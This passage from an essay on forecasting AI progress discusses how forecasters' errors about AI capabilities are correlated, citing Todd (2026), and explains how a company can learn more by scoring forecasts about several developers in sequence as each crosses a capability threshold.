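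Forecasters' errors are also correlated. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd had underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Like the expert panels' misses, these errors come largely from one burst of progress, and a single slow year could make the same people's forecasts look too high.

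Company A can learn more from forecasts about several developers by scoring them in sequence. After the first developer crosses the threshold, the forecaster issues new probabilities for the other nine, and the company scores those. A forecaster who expected crossings to cluster will raise the nine probabilities sharply and score well if the other developers also cross. One who treated the developers as independent will leave the probabilities at 20% and lose points with each further crossing.
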